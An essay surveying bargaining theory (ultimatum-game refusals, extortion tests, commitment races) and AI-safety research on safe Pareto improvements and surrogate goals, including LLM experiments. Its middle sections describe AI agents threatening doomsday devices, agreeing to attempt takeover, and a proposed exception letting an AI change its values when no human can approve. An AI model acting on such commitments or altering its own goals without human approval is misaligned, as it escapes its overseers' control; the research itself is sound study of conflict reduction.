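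*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) gives a formal version that lets us calculate the loss. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. Whatever the others do, a player must have some response she considers fair to herself, and her acceptable responses must not jump as the others change their behaviour. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome lies in everyone's fair set. The procedure picks one of these outcomes, chosen so that switching to any other mutually fair outcome can't help one player without hurting another.

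One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give 1.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. A player who gets less than 1.1 penalizes the other by holding them 0.1 below 0.8 for every unit of the shortfall. The best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, compared with 0.8 under Armstrong's rule. The penalty therefore lowers each player's payoff by about 0.03, while their disagreement about fairness lowers it by 0.2.

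The procedure doesn't determine which outcome the players get if one player cooperates unconditionally and regards any outcome as fair when he has cooperated, while the other objects only to getting less than the first player. Both then accept every outcome in which the first player cooperates.

### A fair share from outside the game

None of these rules determines the responder's fair share. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" method for finding the fair point and asks what an agent should do with it. The payoffs alone can't determine that point, because they have no common scale. A contributor to *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who are dividing some apples. Alice suggests an even split. Bob replies that each apple is worth 2 on his scale and 1 on hers. He could have doubled all his numbers without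 changing anything he does, so the numbers can't settle who should get more. Methods such as the Shapley value, which gives people shares according to what they contribute, add further principles to get an answer.

The same arithmetic works for a greedy responder. If she decides that her fair share is $8, she accepts $5 with slightly less than 40% probability, and a proposer who wants only money does best by offering $8. Yudkowsky replies that other people will resist. A proposer who meets a robot programmed to reject anything under $9 should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that its builder would have done better to ask for $5. Inflating a claim then gains nothing from people who hold to an even split, though it still works on those who give in. This policy depends on most agents starting from similar standards of fairness. Yudkowsky compares the fair share to a Schelling point, an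 answer people settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

He makes an exception for things that nobody designed. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field won't respond to the refusal. One of Samin's readers asked whether swerving to avoid a rolling boulder would lead other agents to pose as boulders. Samin replied that you should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody sent to make you swerve. To apply the rule, the responder therefore has to know how the thing in front of her got there.

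### What each side has to know about the other

The responder also needs to know what the proposer stands to gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in, which loses the advantage over flat refusal. Even knowing the dollar amounts may not be enough. The 2026 discussion includes a proposer so deep in debt that only $8 would save him. He values a 62% chance of $8 far more than a certain $5, so the rule in the table wouldn't deter him from offering $2.

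The calculation also fails if the proposer can make the offer to someone else. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky warns that a penalty is useless if the other side can get the same unfair price from another person. If each responder accepts $4 with 83% probability and the proposer loses nothing by trying the next one, he will soon get his $6.

The proposer can do even better by returning to the same responder. One of Samin's readers described a proposer who opens with the lowest possible offer and raises it a little after each refusal until the responder accepts. The reader suggested that once she has refused one offer, she should refuse any later offer that is still unfair. Someone replied that a proposer could exploit this too, by opening with $1, which she accepts about half the time, and offering $5 if she refuses. He would then average $7 and she would average $3. The reply recommended always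 rejecting such a proposer's first offer and then explaining that the next one will be final. The reader wasn't satisfied, because people sometimes have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as an alternative that turned out worse than they expected. The responder can't always tell these people from those who are exploiting her, and she would lose some good deals if she always refused to reopen talks.

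For the policy to influence offers, proposers must also know about it. If a proposer can't tell one responder from another, he bases his offer on how people in general behave. Yudkowsky considers a population in which most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, leaving the proposer with $4.90 on average, but some "doves" accept it with 90% probability, leaving him with $6.30. Once more than 1 in 14 responders are doves, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. With the much gentler penalty in Yudkowsky's own formula, about 1 in 80 would be enough. The other responders can compensate by refusing more often, but if four in five responders are doves, offering $3 pays better than offering $5 even if everyone else always refuses it.

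Software could publish its policy by letting others read its code, whereas people have to announce theirs and hope to be believed. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee of a financial technology company describes telling their boss, before a performance review, how likely they would be to stay after each result: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% for being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the die and declined an offer to make the roll verifiable. The employee ran a risk analytics team, and a commenter warned that in most workplaces the same approach would permanently damage trust.

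Another commenter on the same essay asked what happens if the proposer has already fixed his offer before he hears about the policy. Samin answered that the responder should treat his offer like any other, since making an exception would encourage people to commit early. However, the proposer can use the same argument to ignore her policy, and if both reason this way, they will sometimes end up with nothing.

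## The case for making conflict cheaper instead of enforcing fairness

A responder may refuse low offers more often the more unfair they are, relying on the proposer to learn her policy and adjust to it. But the proposer may be relying on her to adjust to his. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) argues that greater intelligence won't necessarily get AI agents out of this position. He and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, study a different approach, which leaves each side's demands unchanged and reduces the damage when those demands clash.

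DiGiovanni thinks a fair demand backed by graded refusals solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the other side will choose its policy as a best reply to yours.

He doubts that agents will converge. For many problems, capable reasoners should end up with the most effective method, but how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will learn different lessons from one that has mostly met hard bargainers. Two agents that aspire to the same decision theory may still model the problem differently or notice different evidence about each other. An agent may also have to bargain over something important long before it reaches its full capability.

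The responder doesn't choose her policy as a best reply to the proposer's, because he could exploit her if she did. But the proposer can reason the same way. He can fix a high demand without looking at her policy and expect many responders to give in.

Fair demands are safer because more kinds of agents accept them, and DiGiovanni doesn't predict that most agents will be greedy. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases and objects only to treating this as guaranteed.

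### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, begins with two AIs competing for a resource. Each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both do so before either sees the other's demand, so the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down. Schelling's two letter-writers had the same problem. Researchers call this rush to commit first a commitment race.

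DiGiovanni's later essay *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026) explains why an agent might choose not to wait and look at the other side's demand before setting its own, though that is the obvious remedy. Suppose Alice and Bob are now AIs that bargain by submitting programs, and Bob can read Alice's program on a server before choosing his own. Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob has read it. She expects him to concede, because someone who looks is probably planning to fit his demand to hers.

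For example, suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10. Each demands either $4 or $6, and both get nothing if the demands total more than $10. If Bob looks first, Alice demands $6 and he gets $4. If he demands $6 without looking, he gets $6 when she has settled for $4 and nothing when she hasn't, so he does better without looking if he is more than two-thirds confident that she has settled for $4. If Alice is equally confident about him, both demand $6 and get nothing. They would be more careful if they lost money when this happened. If each lost $10, Bob would need to be more than 87.5% confident to do better without looking.

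Bob could instead write a program that demands $6 but settles for less if the two demands are incompatible. Alice can exploit this too, by demanding more from any program that backs down. The AIs in the 60% example could make such conditional commitments, but DiGiovanni thinks they might refuse to avoid being exploited this way.

Game theorists often assume that each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. DiGiovanni thinks this assumption is too strong here, because each side has a reason to avoid learning the other's strategy before committing. Bob's past behaviour may not help much in predicting his strategy either, because his earlier bargains probably involved lower stakes, and he has since revised the beliefs behind them. The argument establishes that agents have an incentive to commit blindly, but not how often they would act on it.

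### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the two AIs to agree on whether 60% is too much. In the agenda's formal definition, *p* stands for the programs the agents would have used, *f*(*p*) for the programs after the change, and *uᵢ* for agent *i*'s payoff in the real situation. The change *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

*uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *uᵢ*(*p*)

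for every agent *i* and every *p* in some specified set. It is "safe" because the inequality holds for each *p* separately, so nobody has to estimate how the bargaining would have gone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea for games that people play through representatives. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people could jointly give different instructions, limiting the available strategies or changing how the representatives value outcomes, so that everyone is certain to do at least as well as under the default instructions.

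In the agenda's main examples, the agents make conflict less harmful but commit to bargaining as if the harm were unchanged. For example, two sides could make their usual demands and, if the talks failed, honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Even if the two sides disagree completely about who deserves the territory, they can both prefer a simulated war to a real one.

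### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains them with an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

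The same method works for the button that costs Alice $500 to press and destroys Bob's $10,000. Suppose Bob's agent would pay her $1,000 in 60% of such cases, and Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses.

| Threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button, at a cost of $500 | $400 | $4,600 |
| Burn $500 | $400 | $600 |
| Burn $450 | $420 | $600 |

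This works only if the agent pays as often when Alice threatens to burn money as when she threatens to press the button. If it paid less often, she would go back to the button. When both threats cost her the same, she has no reason to prefer either, so the agenda makes the harmless one slightly cheaper for her, as in the last row. The agent then responds to a threat that costs her $450 as it would have responded to a button that cost her $500. A bigger discount could compensate her for the risk that the agent is less worried than it claims. Bob could instead make his agent less willing to give in to the button, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this changes how the agent treats someone who ignores the surrogate goal out of incompetence.

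Bob doesn't need to decide what Alice deserves, or even whether she is likely to threaten him, but he still pays her $1,000 as often as before. Surrogate goals protect him from the damage of a failed threat, but they don't make threats unprofitable, which was the purpose of probabilistic refusal. The discount even makes threatening him slightly more attractive.

### How a renegotiation program works

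Surrogate goals change what an agent cares about. A renegotiation program leaves that alone and adds a second stage to the bargaining. It starts from the program an agent would otherwise have used and follows these steps:

1. If the other side isn't using a renegotiation program, act exactly as the original program would.
2. If it is, make the original demand anyway.
3. If the demands clash, propose one or more outcomes that both sides prefer to the conflict.
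4. If the two sides' proposals match, accept that outcome. Otherwise, go ahead with the conflict.

In the agenda's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get that share. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then propose that each side try to take over without using doomsday devices. Both prefer this grim outcome to the device being set off.

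If a program lowers its demand whenever demands clash, the other side has a reason to demand more. DiGiovanni argues that a renegotiation program can avoid this by checking what the other side would have demanded from the original program. It then refuses to renegotiate with anyone who demands more because renegotiation is available. The second stage also needn't involve a lower demand, as the example shows.

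*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when agents would choose such programs for themselves. A summary of that work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton), describes strategies that guarantee each player at least as much as the trade they like least. An agent using these strategies falls back only to outcomes that are no better for the other side than conceding everything, so the other side gains nothing by provoking a conflict.

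### A cheaper refusal in the $10 split

This guarantee helps a lot when the alternative is a doomsday device, but it doesn't help a responder who has been offered $2, because the trade she likes least gives her $0 and so does refusing. The same is true of the proposer, so there is no room for a fallback between conceding everything and having no deal.

The agenda doesn't describe a cheaper refusal for the ultimatum game, but its account of surrogate goals suggests one. The responder's refusal is a threat against the proposer, so the proposer's agent would need the surrogate goal. Suppose the players add a "mock refusal" to the game, in which the responder burns $1.90 of her $2 and the proposer keeps his $8, but his agent regards this as no better than losing the $8.

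| Response to an offer of $2 | Responder | Proposer | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $2 | $8 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Mock refusal | $0.10 | $8 | $1.90 |

If the responder uses mock refusals exactly when she would have used real ones, both players do better than with real ones. The proposer's agent still has as much reason to offer $5, because it tries as hard to avoid mock refusals as real ones. The responder has to burn nearly the whole $2, because if a mock refusal cost her nothing, she could use it against offers she would otherwise have accepted.

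This refusal gives the responder bargaining power only because the proposer's agent minds it. The proposer himself loses nothing, so he would profit from an agent that only pretended to mind and kept offering $2. A human proposer couldn't easily make himself mind a refusal that lets him keep his money, so it works only between agents whose goals the other side can check. Otherwise, the responder has to use the refusal that destroys $10.

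### Surrogate goals in language models

Researchers can test whether an AI agent can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

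By default, some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the two kinds of response match trivially. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems, then sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

They compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money:

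- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt this one.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train the model further on examples in which its answers to ordinary threats appear as answers to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps.** A program asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the program asks for a translation into the ordinary threat, then has the model respond to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation.
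- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works in the same way, except that the researchers fine-tune a model for the translation step.

Because the conversations are separate, the model has no information showing that the threat is harmless when it decides. With that information, it might be less likely to give in.

The researchers measured success by comparing how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones, then averaging the squared differences. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same for every language model they used. One of the three-step results is weak because GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced responses.

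A surrogate goal should also not change the agent's other behaviour. An agent with the goal of preventing money from burning might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The researchers therefore wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
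|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and generally didn't make them more likely to give in to pointless ones. Prompting did change how models responded to ordinary threats, and had inconsistent effects on their responses to pointless ones. It also greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it closely matches fine-tuning on threats and interferes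 least with everything else.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published, and the other models they name, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from the same period. A newer model might follow a plain prompt much better, which would remove most of the other methods' advantage. It might also be better at recognising that a surrogate threat is harmless.

The scenarios were also simple. The model could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. A real business could answer hostile adverts with adverts of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent reply to burning money would be. More importantly, the experiments tested only the target of the threat. The method protects Bob only if Alice believes his agent and switches to the harmless threat, and no agent playing Alice had to make that decision.

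### Whether cheaper conflict raises demands

Just as people with insurance sometimes take more risks, bargainers who expect to lose less from a clash may demand more. In the example where Alice and Bob each demanded $4 or $6, removing the extra $10 loss from a clash lowered the confidence Bob needed to make a blind demand from 87.5% to about 67%. A safe Pareto improvement leaves neither side worse off for any given pair of demands, but it can leave them worse off if it changes their demands.

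DiGiovanni raised this objection in 2023 against Yudkowsky's series of fallback bargains. He imagines two AIs, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no fallback. If Clippy agrees to use one, Friendly can safely demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had opted out, but Clippy would have to verify what that demand would have been.

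The 2026 agenda turns this promise into a condition called participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands as if the other side had not taken part. A second condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but only because it had expected the other side to join. If it had known the other side wouldn't, it would have demanded 50%. This agent meets only the first condition. DiGiovanni says the case for requiring the second is less clear, though some researchers consider it important.

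The difference affects when Bob should adopt a surrogate goal. If he gives his agent the goal first and then lets it decide how tough to be, the agent has something to lose from Alice's threats. If Bob decides this himself, knowing that Alice will only burn her own money, he has a strong incentive to choose a tougher agent. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's worry about someone who plans to hand their affairs to such an AI in 20 years and makes many decisions differently until then because of that plan.

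### Making the change believable and worth joining

Alice will switch to burning money only if she believes Bob's agent minds it. DiGiovanni suggests that Bob could give an AI the surrogate goal and delegate the whole negotiation to it. Alice might then need to verify only the AI's goal, not what it would have done in other circumstances. Whether this works is one of the agenda's open questions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the fact. The three-step method might help too, since anyone who could inspect the program would see that the final decision is made without knowledge of the surrogate goal. They would still have to trust the detection and translation steps, and trust Bob not to replace the program.

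Even if a change is believable, both sides must be willing to adopt it. An agent may fear that its openness to a safe Pareto improvement will encourage others to opt out and bargain harder against it. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. For example, each might propose a simulated war under rules that favour its own side.

Work by DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which agents avoid these problems and each prefers to join. The agents can offer a set of fallbacks instead of insisting on one. The results assume that the agents commit independently and can verify precisely how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They also assume that an agent doesn't expect those who opt out to punish it for taking part. DiGiovanni defends the last assumption by pointing out that bargaining harder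 would disqualify the other side from the fallback.

The agenda acknowledges two objections to this defence. First, agents may respond to crude signals, such as whether someone uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from everyone who does. Second, one of the published algorithms offers its fallback too freely, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni says this algorithm needs reworking. He reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument holds when one side commits first, but this still needs checking. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later post, from 2026, on why an agent might opt out, for example to signal aggressiveness.

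DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default if they can. He worries that earlier decisions will prevent this. An AI might make a crude commitment too soon, or its developers might accidentally rule the option out. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would close off these options. So far, he says, the models have mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

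## What separates a refusal from extortion

Many people who recommend refusing unfair offers also think that nobody should make threats or give in to them. These rules seem to conflict, as a contributor to the forum LessWrong noticed in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, which readers were discussing in July 2026. Suppose the proposer plans to offer $1 and keep $9. He only wants more money and doesn't want to hurt the responder. She tells him that if he offers less than $5, she will reject the offer and they will both get nothing. She gives this warning only to change his plan, so it isn't obvious why he should give in to it.

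The questioner compares the responder to a manipulative partner who threatens to break up unless the dishes get done right now. People make this threat only to partners they expect to obey, because they don't really want to break up over the dishes. If the responder's warning is like this, the proposer should ignore it and still offer $1. But the responder should then refuse, because her policy of refusing gets her better offers. Both have followed a rule that looks sensible, and they have lost the whole $10.

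Her warning is a threat in the broad sense. To avoid losing the money, the two players need to agree on whether it is also extortion.

### Armstrong's test and the default it needs

Stuart Armstrong proposes a test in *Extortion and trade negotiations*. The extorter can leave things alone, which leads to the default, or make a threat. The target then surrenders or resists, and if he resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. For this to be extortion, four things must be true:

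- The extorter prefers surrender to every other outcome.
- The target would rather have the default than surrender.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than backing down or never having made it.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

The last condition distinguishes extortion from ordinary bargaining. Negotiators often imply that they will walk away, but walking away usually returns both sides to where they started. Alice's threat to press her button meets all four conditions if the default is that she and Bob each keep their $10,000.

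Whether a responder who demands $5 is extorting the proposer depends on the default. If the default is no deal, her refusal leaves him no worse off than the default, and giving in leaves him $5 better off. Neither condition about the target holds, so she isn't extorting him. But suppose the default is the split he would have got from a responder who made no demands, with $8 for him and $2 for her. Giving in now costs him $3, her refusal costs him $8, and carrying out the threat costs her $2. All four conditions for extortion hold, although only the default has changed.

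Armstrong says his test isn't about fairness. People can extort fair treatment from others, and Armstrong thinks many of the civil rights movement's boycotts would count as extortion, depending on the default.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some of Armstrong's readers proposed tests that don't mention a default. One suggested asking whether the target would do better if everyone knew he never gave in. With extortion he would, because extortionists leave alone people who never pay, but with trade he would miss out on good deals.

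In the ultimatum game, whether the responder's policy is extortion by this test depends on what she would do if she met a proposer who was certain not to budge. If she would give in and take his $2, his stubbornness gets him $8 instead of $5, and her policy is extortion. If she would still refuse, his stubbornness gets him nothing, and her policy is not extortion. The graded acceptance rule is not extortion either, because a proposer who insists on offering $2 expects slightly less than $5 and so gains nothing by being stubborn.

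But a greedy responder can pass the test in the same way. If she thinks she deserves $9 of the $10, she can accept an offer of $5 with a probability just under 20%. A proposer who insists on an even split then expects slightly less than the $1 he would get by giving in. The test detects responders who would relent, which has little to do with how much they want.

The LessWrong questioner points to an extreme example of this distinction in Yudkowsky's novel *Planecrash*. Keltham wants to destroy a universe because he prefers that to letting its Hell continue. He realises that the gods might offer to fix Hell instead, but he refuses to change his plans to get that bargain, because doing so would turn his plan into a threat, which the gods would ignore. He also limits his companion Carissa's influence over the plan, because she only wants Hell fixed and doesn't want the universe destroyed. Similarly,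 a responder who truly prefers nothing to an unfair $2 isn't refusing in order to influence anyone.

The test is also less reliable when other people are watching. In a later essay, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter can carry out the threat to frighten the other nineteen. A reputation for never giving in doesn't protect that target, and the extorter might even welcome such a target.

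Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, by which he means threatening to blow up a deal unless the other side offers better terms. A negotiator who does this to one of twenty possible partners will get fewer and worse offers from the rest. Partners can therefore hold out for fair terms more safely than victims can resist extortion. This assumes the partners are free to deal with someone else and have similar ideas of what is fair. When there are only two parties and no audience, as with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, he thinks extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same.

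A reader objected that Walmart had used brinkmanship very successfully against its suppliers. The reply was that a small supplier with only one possible buyer can't walk away, so "I won't buy from you" amounts to a threat of ruin. Suppose it costs Walmart $1 to investigate a supplier, and no supplier will go below $10. A supplier it has already investigated asks for $10.50. Walmart refuses and publicises the refusal, although a replacement will cost at least $11. It loses at least 50 cents on this purchase to frighten other suppliers. A responder who refuses $5 from the only proposer in town is in a weaker position than Walmart, because there are no other proposers to frighten.

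Another of Armstrong's readers suggested asking whether the target would regret the other party's existence. People wish they had never met an extortionist, but they are glad to have met a trader who sells them something they need. An insurer may describe a house fire vividly, but it doesn't start fires, whereas a protection racket has to burn something down or show that it could. By this standard, the proposer in the ultimatum game has no reason to regret the responder's existence, because he would get nothing without her and still gets $1 if she insists on $9.

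But people can regret the existence of someone who isn't extorting them. In another online discussion, one participant imagined a neighbour who loves loud music and will turn it down for $10. You might well wish he lived elsewhere, but he is only offering a trade. A second neighbour plays loud music so that people will pay him to stop. He differs from the first neighbour because you would be better off if he couldn't sell you silence, since he would then have no reason to make the noise.

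The second neighbour's behaviour also counts as extortion under a definition from one of Armstrong's readers, which is using up costly resources to improve one's bargaining position at someone else's expense. This definition covers some ordinary business practices too. A participant in the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* recalls that nineteenth-century railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to make people buy second-class tickets. However, the definition also covers a responder who pays for a binding commitment to refuse anything under $5, because she is spending money to get a larger part of a fixed sum, just as she would be if she had set the minimum at $9.

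### What philosophers compare a threat with

Philosophers of coercion usually count a proposal as a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than some baseline, and otherwise as an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains why the wording alone doesn't determine which it is. A robber could say "Your money or your life", but so could a company selling a life-saving drug.

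Much of this work builds on Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick's baseline is the normal or expected course of events, where "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagines a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so the slave owner is making a threat.

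The recipient may also prefer what usually happens to what morality requires. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses Nozick's example of a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. Morally, the dealer should supply no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick counts the new condition as a threat too.

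Nozick's rule has an odd consequence in the ultimatum game. A proposer whose $2 offers usually succeed will prefer a baseline in which they keep succeeding, so the first responder to refuse one counts as threatening him, only because so many others had accepted. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from an ethics course, attributes a similar objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. One could say the same of a responder who used to accept $2 and now wants $5.

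In his 1987 book, Alan Wertheimer avoids this problem by using a moral baseline. On his account, to threaten someone is to propose to leave him worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights. The threat is coercive only if it also leaves him no reasonable choice but to comply. The proposer has no right to have his $2 offer accepted, so the responder who refuses it isn't threatening him in this sense.

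The moral baseline can turn what looks like an offer into a threat. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another handout from the same course, describes someone who will rescue a drowning man for $10,000. This is an offer by the ordinary course of events, in which the man would die, but a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him. Wertheimer also describes a third baseline, which depends on how the proposal feels to the recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that he chooses among the three according to what is at issue. For instance, pressure that makes a confession invalid may not be enough to excuse a crime.

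In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) asks what people may bring to a negotiation. He forbids them to better their own position by worsening someone else's, compared with how things would have been if they had never interacted. He calls this rule the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who claim land leave "enough, and as good" for others. The proviso rules out two other proposed starting points for bargaining. James Buchanan proposed starting from what each side would get if nobody cooperated, and John Harsanyi from what each would get if both carried out their threats.

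Gauthier's argument for the proviso is partly practical, since deals that start from theft need constant enforcement. In a passage that *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes, he imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then suggests a deal. Gauthier writes that he might have to accept, but "will not voluntarily comply".

The proviso still allows a lot of hard bargaining. You could charge a man drowning in a pond $10,000 for a rescue, because he would have drowned if you had never met, but you couldn't push him in so that you could charge him. Similarly, the players in the ultimatum game would both have nothing without each other, so a responder can refuse any offer without violating the proviso.

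Philosophers have also asked whether a low offer can be coercive. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute worker on an island whose only employer pays barely enough to live on and stops anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing, but Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because he compares it with what she could get if the employer left her alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it might be clearer to say that the coercion lies in whatever the employer does to stop her leaving. On either view, a proposer who drove off the responder's other buyers and then offered her $2 would have a weak complaint if she refused.

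### Five cases

The tests give different answers in these five cases:

1. A responder who wants $5 rejects $2 out of $10.
2. A responder refuses anything below $9.
3. A responder who wants $5 warns that she will reject anything less and will also pay $1 to destroy $3 of the proposer's own savings.
4. Customers boycott a company until it treats them fairly.
5. A photographer offers to sell compromising pictures to the people in them.

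In the table, "yes" means the act counts as extortion, or as a threat in the philosophers' narrower sense. For the first test, the default is no deal in the first three cases, no purchases in the boycott, and the pictures staying private in the last. The final test, which I added, is only whether someone is demanding more than a fair share.

| Test | Reject $2 | Refuse under $9 | Destroy savings | Boycott | Sell pictures |
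|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target ends up below the default | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Target does better if known never to give in | If she would relent | If she would relent | If she would relent | If they would relent | If he would relent |
| Target regrets the other party's existence | No | No | If she carries it out | No | Yes |
| Someone spends resources only for leverage | If she pays to commit herself | If she pays to commit herself | Yes | Yes | If he went looking for couples |
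| Target ends up worse off than expected | If $2 usually succeeds | If lower offers usually succeed | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Target ends up worse off than he ought to be | No | If she owes him a fair deal | Yes | No | If they have a right to privacy |
| Someone gains by worsening the target's position | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demand exceeds a fair share | No | Yes | No | No | Depends on the fee |

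Destroying the savings comes closest to a clear case of extortion, although the responder wants only an even split. If the proposer ignores her, he ends up $3 poorer than if they had never met, and she ends up $1 poorer. If he complies, he is $5 richer. Philosophers call this a "throffer", because it combines a threat with an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats throffers as threats, since the worse outcome is below the baseline. This one might still not be coercion under Wertheimer's second condition, because someone who stands to lose $3 has a reasonable alternative to giving in.

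Whether a boycott is a refusal or extortion depends on whether the company can count its customers' past spending as part of the baseline. If it can, the boycott takes something away from the company; otherwise, the customers are only declining to buy, as anyone may. The spending test counts even a boycott against segregation as extortion, because the customers give up goods they would have liked purely to put pressure on the company.

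Small changes to the photographer's story can change whether his demand counts as extortion. In Armstrong's first version, the couple are having an affair and happen to appear in a picture of someone else. The photographer might then be charging a reasonable fee for not using a picture he could have published. In the second, he hangs around places where couples meet in secret. In the third, no photographer does this deliberately, but those who work elsewhere can't make a profit and change jobs, so only those who happen to work near such places are left. These photographers spend nothing on finding victims, yet the couple face the same demand.

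The photographer may have every right to publish a picture, but selling his silence still looks like blackmail. This is also a problem for a popular view, defended by the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman, that a threat is wrong if carrying it out would be wrong. Stephen White explains the wrong differently. He thinks a blackmailer makes the victim responsible for preventing something that shouldn't be the victim's responsibility. Berman's principle doesn't rule out the greedy responder's threat either. If she has a right to turn down any deal, then under Berman's principle she may also threaten to turn down everything under $9.

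### Refusing $2 and refusing $8

A responder who insists on $5 will refuse $2, and one who insists on $9 will refuse $8. Both refusals leave the proposer with nothing, which is what he would have had without a deal. If no deal is the baseline, neither responder has harmed him.

Raising the proposer's baseline doesn't distinguish the two refusals. Both leave him with nothing, which is $5 below a baseline of $5 and $8 below a baseline of $8. If we judge the responders by how far he falls below any fixed baseline, we must therefore condemn both or neither.

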